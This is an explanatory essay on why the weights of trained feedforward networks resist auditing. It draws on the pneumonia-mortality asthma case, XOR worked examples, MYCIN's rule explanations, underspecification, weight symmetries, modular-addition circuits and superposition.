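# The missing audit trail in feedforward neural networks: why learned weights resist explanation of what they encode or forget

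## Feedforward networks and what a record of learning would contain

A feedforward neural network, also called a multilayer perceptron, is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units. It takes in numbers that describe a case, passes signals from layer to layer without looping back, and outputs a prediction. The rule that connects input to prediction comes from a training procedure rather than a programmer. The procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that scale the signal on each connection, until the outputs come close to the known answers for a set of examples. Even if the trained network predicts very well, its weights contain no readable record of which patterns they encode, which examples produced those patterns, or which patterns later training destroyed.

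### The pneumonia study

In the 1990s a group of researchers, most of them at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, had to decide whether such a network was safe to use on patients. They wanted to lower the cost of care by identifying pneumonia patients whom doctors could treat at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) describe the first large comparison in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*. They used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals with pneumonia, about 11 per cent of whom died. They built models on 9,847 of these cases and tested them on the other 4,352. They compared eight methods, among them logistic regression (a weighted sum of findings turned into a probability), a neural network and a program that learned if-then rules. The network received 46 findings, such as age, blood pressure,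 asthma and chest X-ray results. Seventeen of these were entered both as a measurement and as a category, giving 63 inputs. The network had eight hidden units, which lie between input and output, and about 600 weights.

Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, give a typical rule from the rule learner: if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5, predict low risk. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, later described a stranger rule in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The program had learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

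Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, which probably explains the pattern. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. Caruana's later talk abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), adds that asthmatics probably notice trouble with their breathing sooner and so reach care earlier. This explanation came from the doctors, and neither account reports a test of it, but it fits the data well. It also exposes a weak point in the study's design. Every patient in the 1997 data was already in hospital, so Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death under hospital treatment would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for asthmatics, so a model that scored them as low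 risk would have been accurate on the test set but could have led doctors to send them home.

The group rejected the neural network, although Caruana and his co-authors call the networks the most accurate models in the project. They give the network an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the bad outcome above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) These figures match a second study by Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, which trained on 1,601 patients, tested on 686, and counted intensive care and severe complications as well as death. In that study the network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774, but the rule learner scored 0.851, too close to the network for the test to separate them, and logistic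 regression had scored 0.828 with fewer training cases. On the larger 1997 data, the network's lead over logistic regression was only about 0.02, and the error rates of all eight models lay within one percentage point of each other. The group gave up some accuracy for readability, but probably less than the gap between 0.86 and 0.77 suggests.

The researchers could have fixed the network's asthma problem by retraining it without asthmatics, dropping the asthma input, or changing the target values for those patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, they ruled the network out because they could not tell what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have received quick and aggressive care, which could have led the network to score pregnancy as protective. Logistic regression had picked up the asthma pattern too, but in a single weight whose sign the researchers could change.

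The team inferred that the network had learned the asthma pattern because a weaker method had found it in the same data; nobody had read it off the network itself. A suspected pattern like this is easy to check by switching the asthma entry in a patient's record from "no" to "yes" and seeing whether the predicted risk falls. Patterns that nobody suspects are harder to find, because even if all 46 findings were yes-or-no answers, they would allow some 70 trillion combinations. Caruana and his co-authors later returned to the 1997 data with a model that adds up a separate, plottable curve for each finding, plus a few for pairs. They saw that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk. Caruana believes that the old network had learned the chest-pain pattern too, and that nobody noticed it during the project's evaluation.

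### From inputs to output

The arithmetic inside such a network is short. Write the inputs as a list of numbers x. A network with one hidden layer computes

h = f(Wx + b)

y = Vh + c

Here W and V are tables of weights, b and c are biases (constants added to each sum), h is the list of hidden-unit values, and y is the output. The function f is nonlinear, and without it the two steps would reduce to one weighted sum. A common choice is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

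A small case makes the steps visible. The exclusive-or function, XOR, takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No single weighted sum can do this. The chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*, from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, gives a network with two hidden units that can:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2h2

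| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A reader can say what each part does. The first hidden unit counts how many inputs are on, the second responds only when both are, and the output subtracts twice the second from the first, which gives zero when both inputs are on. But these numbers were chosen by hand. According to the textbook, other solutions exist, and training would usually not produce whole numbers like these.

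### How training changes the weights

Training begins with small random weights and a measure of error called the loss. For one example with output y and desired output d, a simple loss is the squared error, L = (y − d)², and the loss on a set of examples is the average of their individual losses. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. Moving every parameter against its slope lowers the loss if the step is small enough.

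Backpropagation finds all the slopes in one sweep from the output back to the input. Suppose the weight from h2 to the output in the XOR network above is −1 instead of the correct −2. The network still gets the first three rows of the table right, but it outputs 1 instead of 0 for the input (1, 1). The loss on that example is 1, and the average over all four is 0.25.

The sweep starts at the output, where the slope of the loss is 2(y − d) = 2. The slope for each weight leading into the output is this output slope times the value of the hidden unit the weight comes from, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 for the weight from h1 and 2 × 1 = 2 for the weight from h2. The slope at each hidden unit is the output slope times the weight connecting that unit to the output, which gives 2 × 1 = 2 at h1 and 2 × (−1) = −2 at h2. Multiplying these hidden-unit slopes by the inputs gives the slopes for the first layer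 of weights. In a deeper network, the same multiplication continues layer by layer.

Averaging over a large training set at every step is expensive, so most training uses a minibatch, a small random sample of examples, and replaces it with a fresh one at the next step. The update for each weight is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η g(t)

where t counts the steps, g(t) is the average gradient over the minibatch for that weight, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step.

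The faulty XOR network can be trained with all four examples as the batch and η set to 0.1. Three of the examples have no error and contribute nothing to the slopes. The average slope for the weight from h1 to the output is 4/4 = 1, so that weight goes from 1 to 0.9. The weight from h2 goes from −1 to −1.05, and the other seven parameters shift by 0.05 each. This one step lowers the answer for (1, 1) from 1 to about 0.41 and the average loss from 0.25 to about 0.10. It also lowers the answers for (0, 1) and (1, 0), which were exactly right, from 1 to about 0.66. Further steps over the same four examples can correct these new errors, but if training moved on to new examples without the old ones, nothing would correct them. At its worst, this side effect becomes catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt loss of earlier learning.

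The value 0.9 came from the example (1, 1), but nothing in the number records that. A different example, or several that pushed the value in different directions, could have produced the same result. The network in the 1997 pneumonia study went through its 9,847 training cases 20,000 times, so nearly 200 million presentations of a patient were combined into about 600 numbers. It also used momentum, a common refinement that carries part of each step (here, nine-tenths) over into the next, so even a single step mixed the effects of many earlier ones.

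### Programs that can list their rules

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise on bacterial infections. Unlike a feedforward network, the program drew its conclusions from several hundred if-then rules that specialists had supplied. During a consultation it kept a record that Scott, Clancey and colleagues call a history tree in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each node held a goal, such as identifying an organism, along with the questions MYCIN asked the user, the rules it tried, whether each rule succeeded and, if not, which condition failed.

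This let users question the program. In one recorded session, MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The user types WHY, and the program displays rule 37. The organism is already known to be a gram-negative, facultative rod, so under this rule, if the infection did not start in hospital, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to the enterobacteria. The user then types HOW to find out where one of those facts came from, and the program displays rule 27. When the user asks the same about another fact, the program replies that the user supplied it in answer to question 11. MYCIN could also answer general questions about its rules, such as how it determines that an organism might be streptococcus.

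A decision tree needs no separate explanation facility because the path a case follows through it is the reason for its result. Each branching point tests one finding, each branch stands for a range of values, and each end point gives a prediction. A tree for XOR would test x1 and then x2, and the path "x1 is 1, x2 is 1" would end at 0. The network in the table gives the same answer for the same input through h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, but a person can interpret those two values only after working out what the units do.

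The rule sets in the 1997 pneumonia study were easier to inspect and amend than the neural network, and size does not explain the difference. The rule sets had 90 to 427 rules and, by Cooper and colleagues' count, an average of 475 conditions, not far short of the network's 600 or so weights. But a condition such as "age under 23" means the same thing wherever it appears, and a doctor can remove one rule without changing the others. Cooper and colleagues describe the network as a black box, hard to inspect for what it has learned and hard to amend with medical knowledge that the data lack. Later researchers devised ways to translate trained networks into rules, with mixed success.

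MYCIN's record also had gaps. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes how Clancey tried to teach medical students from its rules and found that the reasons behind them were missing. For example, one rule forbids tetracycline for children under eight because the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. The specialists knew this reason, but the people writing the rules had seen no need to include it.

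### Origin, content and loss

An audit trail for a trained network would consist of three records. The record of origin would show which training examples produced a given pattern. For the pneumonia network, these would be the patients whose good recoveries led it to score asthma as harmless. The record of content would list all the patterns the weights encode now, including the network's association for chest pain and, if it learned one, for pregnancy. The record of loss would show which patterns the network once had and has since lost. A hospital that retrained the network on a new year's patients could use this record to check whether it still recognised some rare and dangerous combination from the old data.

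A method can keep some of these records without the others, as the nearest-neighbour method in the 1997 study shows. It builds no model. It keeps all 9,847 training cases and estimates a new patient's risk as the share of deaths among the 400 most similar ones. Its record of origin is complete, since a doctor could pull the 400 files behind any prediction, and nothing is lost unless somebody deletes a case. But it has no record of content, such as a statement about asthma. It also predicted worse than the network. Among the 30 per cent of patients each method rated safest, an average of 1.5 per cent died in the nearest-neighbour group, against 0.9 per cent in the network's.

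MYCIN is nearly the opposite case. Its rules could be printed, and comparing an old printout with a new one would reveal any deleted rule, but the system did not record the specialists' grounds for each rule. The origin of a learned rule is easier to trace. The rule learner scored each rule by counting the training cases that matched its conditions and how often its prediction was correct for them, so anyone with the data can find those cases again. For the asthma rule, those cases were the asthmatic patients, and the doctors could work out from there what had happened.

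Explaining a single output is a weaker demand than any of the three. Suppose a network gives a patient a low risk score, and some method reports that youth and normal blood pressure lowered it most. That may be correct and useful, but it doesn't show which training cases gave those findings their influence, or what the network would do with a patient who has asthma. Caruana and colleagues also distinguish understanding a prediction from understanding a model. Their second example, a readable model that predicts whether patients will be back in hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000 terms. For one patient with a predicted probability of 0.93, the top terms were counts of earlier hospital stays, including 19 in the past twelve months. A doctor can quickly understand that without looking at the other terms. In that model, at least, the doctor could also read the others, since each has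 its own label and curve.

A feedforward network has no such list behind the explanation, although nothing in the network is hidden. Anyone with the file can print the exact value of every weight, rerun any calculation, and change any number to see what happens. The pneumonia network's weights would fill a few sheets of paper, but none would be labeled as related to asthma, and none would show which patients' data changed it or what it used to do.

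## Why correct outputs leave the hidden layers undetermined

The pneumonia network's training data showed whether each patient died, which was the correct output, but gave no correct values for the eight hidden units. The same is true of ordinary feedforward networks. According to *Deep Feedforward Networks*, the training examples specify what the output layer must produce at each point, but not how the other layers must behave. This is input-output supervision, in which the only teaching signal is the difference between the network's output and the desired output.

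Backpropagation turns that difference into an error for each hidden unit. If a_j is the weighted sum entering hidden unit j, so that h_j = f(a_j), the error is

δ_j = f′(a_j) × Σ_k v_kj δ_k

Here δ_k is the error at unit k in the next layer, v_kj is the weight from unit j to unit k, and the sum runs over the units that receive a signal from j. The factor f′(a_j) is the slope of the activation function, which for a ReLU is 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise. δ_j is the rate at which the loss rises as a_j increases. It is usually called the "error", which is slightly misleading because the unit has no correct value.

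In the faulty XOR network, the error at h2 on the input (1, 1) was −2, so a higher h2 would lower the loss on this example. Nothing in the calculation identifies h2 as a detector for both inputs being on. If its outgoing weight had been +1, the same output error would have given +2, and training would have pushed the unit down. Since weights start at random, chance plays a large part in which direction each unit moves, and therefore in what role it ends up with.

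The paper that made backpropagation widely known, *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* by Rumelhart et al. (1986), presents this freedom as the method's main attraction. Hidden units come to represent important features of the task without anyone having to specify them, which simpler methods such as the perceptron procedure could not achieve. The price is that nobody has specified them. (Some later designs do give intermediate units targets of their own.)

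### Two networks for the same four answers

The textbook's XOR network works by counting the inputs that are on. A different network with two hidden units also solves the problem:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

Here h1 is active only when x1 is larger, h2 only when x2 is larger, and the output is the absolute difference between the inputs. The table compares this difference network with the textbook's counting network.

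| Input (x1, x2) | Counting network: h1, h2 | Output | Difference network: h1, h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both networks have zero loss on the four training examples, so every δ is also zero, and gradient descent that reached either network would stay there. But their hidden layers keep different information, so a record of what one encodes would be wrong for the other. The counting network's hidden values are the same for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so they no longer show which input was on. The difference network's hidden values distinguish those two cases but are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

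The two networks also give different outputs for some inputs outside the training set. They agree along the edges of the square whose corners are the training examples, but inside it their outputs differ by twice the distance to the nearest edge, reaching 1 at the centre. A fifth training example at (0.5, 0.5) would rule out one of them, but infinitely many other networks would still fit all five.

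Larger hidden layers leave more room for different solutions. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, observe that with the right connections and enough hidden units, some internal representation can support any required mapping from inputs to outputs. This guarantees that a solution exists, but not that it is unique. Their XOR solution, like the counting network, adds a feature that detects when both inputs are on.

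### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues called the practical version of this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data but behave differently on other data. The models may differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Testing on more data of the same kind does not distinguish them, just as rechecking the four XOR inputs does not distinguish networks that already get all four right.

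Christodoulou and colleagues estimated that 86 per cent of medical imaging papers on classifying images, and 53 per cent of those on outlining structures in images, had a more than 5 per cent probability of falsely claiming that a new model beat an old one. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points out that this estimate leaves out the differences between seeds. Including them raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model is better, because if two runs of the same method can differ significantly, a difference between two methods may be due only to the seeds.

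Researchers usually look for underspecification with stress tests, which check a model's behaviour on inputs chosen to expose bad solutions. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) does this for a model of prostate cancer risk. It plots predicted risk against one finding at a time and looks for places where the curve contradicts clinical expectation. A test like this would probably have caught the asthma pattern in the pneumonia network, but it requires someone to have an expectation about asthma, and it does not examine the hidden units.

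*You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that the same problem affects attempts to make AI systems behave as their designers intend. Two models with equally low loss may solve a task in qualitatively different ways, so the authors want researchers to study internal structure as well as test results. They also quote the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's warning that in such models "the role of the parameter is not uniquely determined", so checking the parameters may not reveal how a model solves the task either. The simplest reason is that many weight settings give exactly the same function.

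### Relabelled copies of one network

Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the output, because the next layer only sums their contributions. A layer of h units therefore has h! orderings (h × (h − 1) × … × 1) that produce the same output.

Units that use tanh, an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1, have a further symmetry. Since tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias reverses the sign of its output, and reversing the signs of its outgoing weights cancels the change. Each unit's signs can be reversed independently, which gives 2^h combinations. A layer of h units therefore has h! × 2^h equivalent settings in total, as long as the units are all distinct and in use. Three tanh units have 6 × 8 = 48 equivalent settings, and eight units, the size of the pneumonia network's hidden layer, have more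 than ten million.

ReLU units allow rescaling but not sign flips. For any positive number c, ReLU(ct) = c ReLU(t), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged. In the counting network, h2 could be ReLU(10x1 + 10x2 − 10) with an outgoing weight of −0.2 instead of −2. Since c can be any positive number, there are infinitely many equivalent settings. A large weight from the asthma input to a ReLU unit therefore would not by itself show that asthma matters much, because the unit's outgoing weight might be tiny.

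Hector Sussmann proved in 1992 that if two minimal networks of a certain class give the same output for every possible input, one can be turned into the other by reordering hidden units and flipping signs. As *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020) restates the result, it covers networks with a single output and one hidden layer of tanh units. A network is minimal if no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. This excludes units with no effect, units with a constant value, and pairs of units whose input sums are always equal or opposite.

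In 1994, Charles Fefferman extended the result to tanh networks with more layers, under technical conditions that *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) sets out. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (2026) proves a similar result for almost all polynomial activation functions of high enough degree. For these functions, the weights are unique up to reordering unless the network has an inactive neuron or two neurons in one layer with the same incoming weights.

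Two ReLU networks can compute the same function even when no reordering or rescaling of their units turns one into the other. For example, a network might add the outputs of three units whose input sums always total zero, such as x1, x2 and −x1 − x2. Reversing the signs of all three sums gives a second network with the same output for every input. For (1, −2), the original units give 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and the reversed ones give 0 + 2 + 0 = 2.

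Reordering, sign flips and rescaling leave an explanation essentially intact, much like renaming the variables in a computer program or changing the units of a measurement. If an analyst finds that unit 3 responds to low blood pressure, the same finding holds for unit 7 in a reordered copy. No such change would turn an explanation of the counting network into an explanation of the difference network. Theorems like Sussmann's don't rule out such pairs, because they assume that the networks agree on every possible input, while in practice they are trained on only a finite set of examples.

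### One image, two hidden structures

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose outputs agree on nearly every input. Each network draws a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre as inputs and producing the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. The finished picture therefore shows the network's behaviour across its whole input space. Each hidden unit's activity also forms a picture, and together these pictures show how the network builds up the image layer by layer.

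Kumar and colleagues took their reference networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images, chose one or more, and received a new generation made by randomly altering the networks that produced them. Other users could carry on from a published image. Nobody set a target at the start, and the networks grew from small to large. Kumar and colleagues chose three of the results (a skull, a butterfly and an apple) and converted each network into a layered one that performs the same computation. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the picture, using all 65,536 pixels at every step for 100,000 steps.

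The trained networks produced almost the same pictures as the evolved ones, but with very different hidden units. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and the network has only 24 distinct hidden patterns. In the trained skull network, the hidden patterns are irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network encode a single concept, such as the shape shared by the two halves of the skull, and entangled because things that should vary separately affect one another. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

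Researchers tested the difference between the evolved and trained networks by changing one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. In the evolved networks, one weight changed the height of the skull's mouth, another made the skull wink, and a third swung the apple's stem from side to side. In the network trained to draw the skull, every weight change produced meaningless distortion. In the one trained to draw the apple, weights that changed the apple's size also changed its stem.

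Some of this disorder could be an artefact of looking at single units, since a network might store its concepts along directions that combine many units. Kumar and colleagues therefore replotted the trained skull network's hidden layers along the directions of greatest variation, but the layers looked only slightly more orderly. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, and again the evolved network's skull changed sensibly while the trained network's skull lost its shape. Trained networks made only of ReLU units showed the same disorder.

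Theorems like Sussmann's make the weights nearly unique, but only for networks with exactly equal outputs and no redundant units. These pictures are only nearly equal, and networks with slightly different outputs can have very different weights. The converted evolved networks also have many redundant units, because they carry values unchanged from layer to layer. Real networks usually fail both conditions, so the theorems are of little practical help to an auditor.

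The study covers only three pictures, which people had selected because they liked them. The evolved networks also used a mix of activation functions, including the bell-shaped Gaussian, which makes symmetry easy to produce. Kumar and colleagues judged by eye whether a change was "meaningful" and hand-picked the published examples, although the full set is public. The comparison also doesn't isolate gradient descent as the cause. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which evolution aimed at a fixed target picture also produced bloated networks, so the history of the search may matter more than the algorithm. They left open whether training on many skulls instead of one would produce a unified representation.

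Two follow-up studies from 2026 address some of these gaps. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) replaced judgement by eye with a score. They altered each nonzero weight separately, used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed a skull (or butterfly, or apple), and calculated the share of weights that passed this test. Networks pruned with three standard methods scored 0 on all three pictures. Scores rose above 0 on every picture when the researchers instead repeatedly removed units that closely resembled others in the same layer and retrained the network. The number of layers that gave the highest score differed from picture to picture. The score depends on another model's judgement, but the results suggest that gradient descent can find more orderly solutions when the wiring favours them.

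In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) kept the network's wiring the same and changed the loss. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's hidden activity, and penalised the first for activity that the second reconstructed badly. The resulting butterfly network had visibly more regular hidden units and nearly the same output, which is good evidence that the ordinary loss did not favour either structure. The penalty also sped up generalisation on division modulo 97, where a small transformer trained with it needed about 12 times fewer steps than one with only the standard penalty on large weights.

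It is much less clear how far fracture extends to large models. Kumar and colleagues offer behavioural hints. For example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed each time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made that mistake, and a wrong answer is weak evidence about internal structure anyway. There is also evidence against fracture. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B reuses one base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums, months and days of the week. The fracture hypothesis would predict less sharing of this kind.

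### Two algorithms for clock arithmetic, or one

Modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, allows a more exact comparison. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition with 59 numbers, which gives only 3,481 possible input pairs. They reported that networks with perfect accuracy used different algorithms.

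Both algorithms place each number t on a circle at the angle wt, where w is a multiple of 2π/59. The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles. The score for a candidate answer c is then

cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the correct sum. Adding angles requires the network to multiply coordinates together. The Pizza algorithm avoids this by taking the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which falls somewhere inside the circle. The line from the centre through that point depends on a + b, so it identifies the answer. The score becomes

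|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor comes from the midpoint's distance from the centre. If a and b are nearly opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre and the answer becomes unreliable. A network can compensate by using several circles with different values of w. Pizza needs absolute values instead of multiplication, and ReLU units compute absolute values easily, as in the XOR difference network.

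Zhong and colleagues used a single setting to switch between the Clock and Pizza methods. Their networks were transformers, in which a step called attention combines information from different positions in amounts that depend on the input. Fixing those amounts made the network equivalent to a ReLU multilayer perceptron. When they isolated one circle in such a network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its outputs and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. The network's accuracy was 32.8 per cent with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. Its errors were concentrated where the Pizza formula predicts them. A network with ordinary attention kept perfect accuracy on three circles, and its scores did not depend on a − b in the same way. As the setting varied between these extremes, the networks switched fairly sharply from one pattern to the other.

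These two algorithms did not cover most of the results. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6 and 12 per cent for networks with two to four layers. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left largely unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that they also did not explain how the ReLU layer in Pizza works, having only confirmed what it does by trying every input.

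McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later challenged the claim that the algorithms differ. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that multilayer perceptrons and transformers all carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of units with the same wave frequency narrows the answer to a set of nearby candidates on its circle, and together the groups single out one. The number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the researchers found this pattern in both kinds of network.

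Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then re-examined the networks Zhong and colleagues had published. In the one labelled Clock, two directions accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation in a group of first-layer units, and they formed the same disc as in the Pizza network. Across more than 700 trained networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable on this measure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. A perceptron that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus (the surface of a ring) spread over four directions. They count this as the same family, since flattening the torus produces the disc.

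This seems to me a strong correction to the 2023 result at the level of the overall method, but a weaker one at the level of implementation. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. By that standard the networks agree, although their implementations vary. Their theory also treats a network's frequencies as random draws, so two networks can share the method with no frequencies in common. Perfect accuracy does not determine the shape of the waves either. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that three idealised ReLU networks, built from different combinations of square and cosine waves, all reach perfect accuracy as the hidden layer grows.

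### What convergence restores

The universality hypothesis is that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar internal features. It has some support outside arithmetic. In 2015 Li, Yosinski and colleagues compared separately trained image classifiers and found that some features, but not all, appeared reliably in every network. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa reordered the hidden units of one network to match those of another trained separately. In some cases, especially with wide networks, they could then average the two sets of weights with little or no loss of accuracy.

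The XOR networks show why the reordering matters. Swapping the counting network's two hidden units and averaging the result with the original, weight by weight, produces a network that outputs 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 on the four inputs instead of 0, 1, 1 and 0. Both of the networks being averaged were correct and differed only in the order of their units. Undoing the swap before averaging restores the correct outputs. With the counting and difference networks, by contrast, the average gets two of the four answers wrong whichever way the units are paired. Successful alignment is therefore decent evidence that two networks differ mostly in labelling, but it doesn't show what any unit represents.

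If convergence were reliable, an analyst could study one network thoroughly and expect to find much the same in others trained the same way. This would greatly reduce the work of recording what the networks contain, but the analyst would still have to do the first analysis, and even a single fixed network can have several rival explanations. A pattern that many networks share can also still be unsafe. The asthma pattern appeared in both the rule learner and logistic regression because it was in the data, and a hundred neural networks might well have learned it too.

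Convergence is also likely to be weakest where an auditor most needs it. In modular addition, every pair of inputs has one right answer, and a researcher can check them all. A hospital's records, by contrast, may contain thousands of elderly patients and only a handful of pregnant women. Networks trained on those records would probably treat age similarly, but they could treat pregnancy quite differently with almost no effect on their average loss.

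## Why one neuron or weight rarely stands for one pattern

Feedforward networks often use a distributed representation, in which several units together represent each pattern and each unit helps represent several patterns. If the pneumonia network did learn to score pregnancy as protective, that association may therefore be harder to find than if one hidden unit responded only to pregnancy.

A network can distinguish more patterns when it represents each one with a combination of units instead of a single unit. With one unit per pattern, eight on-off units can distinguish eight patterns. If any combination of units can stand for a pattern, the same eight can distinguish 2^8, or 256. But an analyst who looks at one unit can no longer tell which pattern is present.

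### NETtalk's hidden units

Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg encountered this problem in the mid-1980s with NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. It received seven characters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one. Each position had 29 possible characters, which gave 203 inputs. These fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 outputs that described how the mouth forms the sound and where the stress falls. The network had 18,629 adjustable weights.

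A few hidden units had obvious roles (one responded only to vowels), but most took part in more than one letter-to-sound correspondence. The layer was easier to interpret as a whole. For each correspondence, such as the letter c pronounced as k, Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the activity of all 80 units, then grouped the averages by similarity. Vowels separated from consonants, and similar sounds ended up close together. Networks trained from different random starting weights produced much the same groups, even though their learned weights were entirely different. Removing some hidden units made the speech worse but left it understandable.

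The analysts could tell which sounds the network treated as alike, but not what most individual units were for or which words had shaped them. They also chose the correspondences before averaging, so they could have missed a pattern that cut across those categories.

Researchers later found the same difficulty in larger networks. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that single neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts. In 2020 Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming terms and proper names.

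### Five features on two neurons

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a pattern in the input that the network represents as a direction in the space of the layer's activations. If v_i is the direction for feature i and f_i is how strongly that feature is present, the layer's activation is the sum

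a = f_1 v_1 + f_2 v_2 + … + f_n v_n

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do this when the features are rare enough. They generated artificial inputs x made of n features. Each feature was zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze these n numbers onto fewer hidden neurons and then recover them:

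h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction v_i. The table Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged, so the network reads each feature along the same direction it used to write it. The loss was the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by feature importance.

When a network with two hidden neurons was trained on five features, the number it kept depended on how sparse the features were. When features were almost always present, the network gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

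The simplest pentagon has five directions of length 1, each 72 degrees from the next:

| Feature | Angle | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.309 | 0.951 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.809 | 0.588 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.809 | −0.588 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.309 | −0.951 |

The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for the other pairs. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, and the biases are zero, the five readouts are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero. Two false signals of 0.309 remain, so the squared error is 2 × 0.309², or about 0.19.

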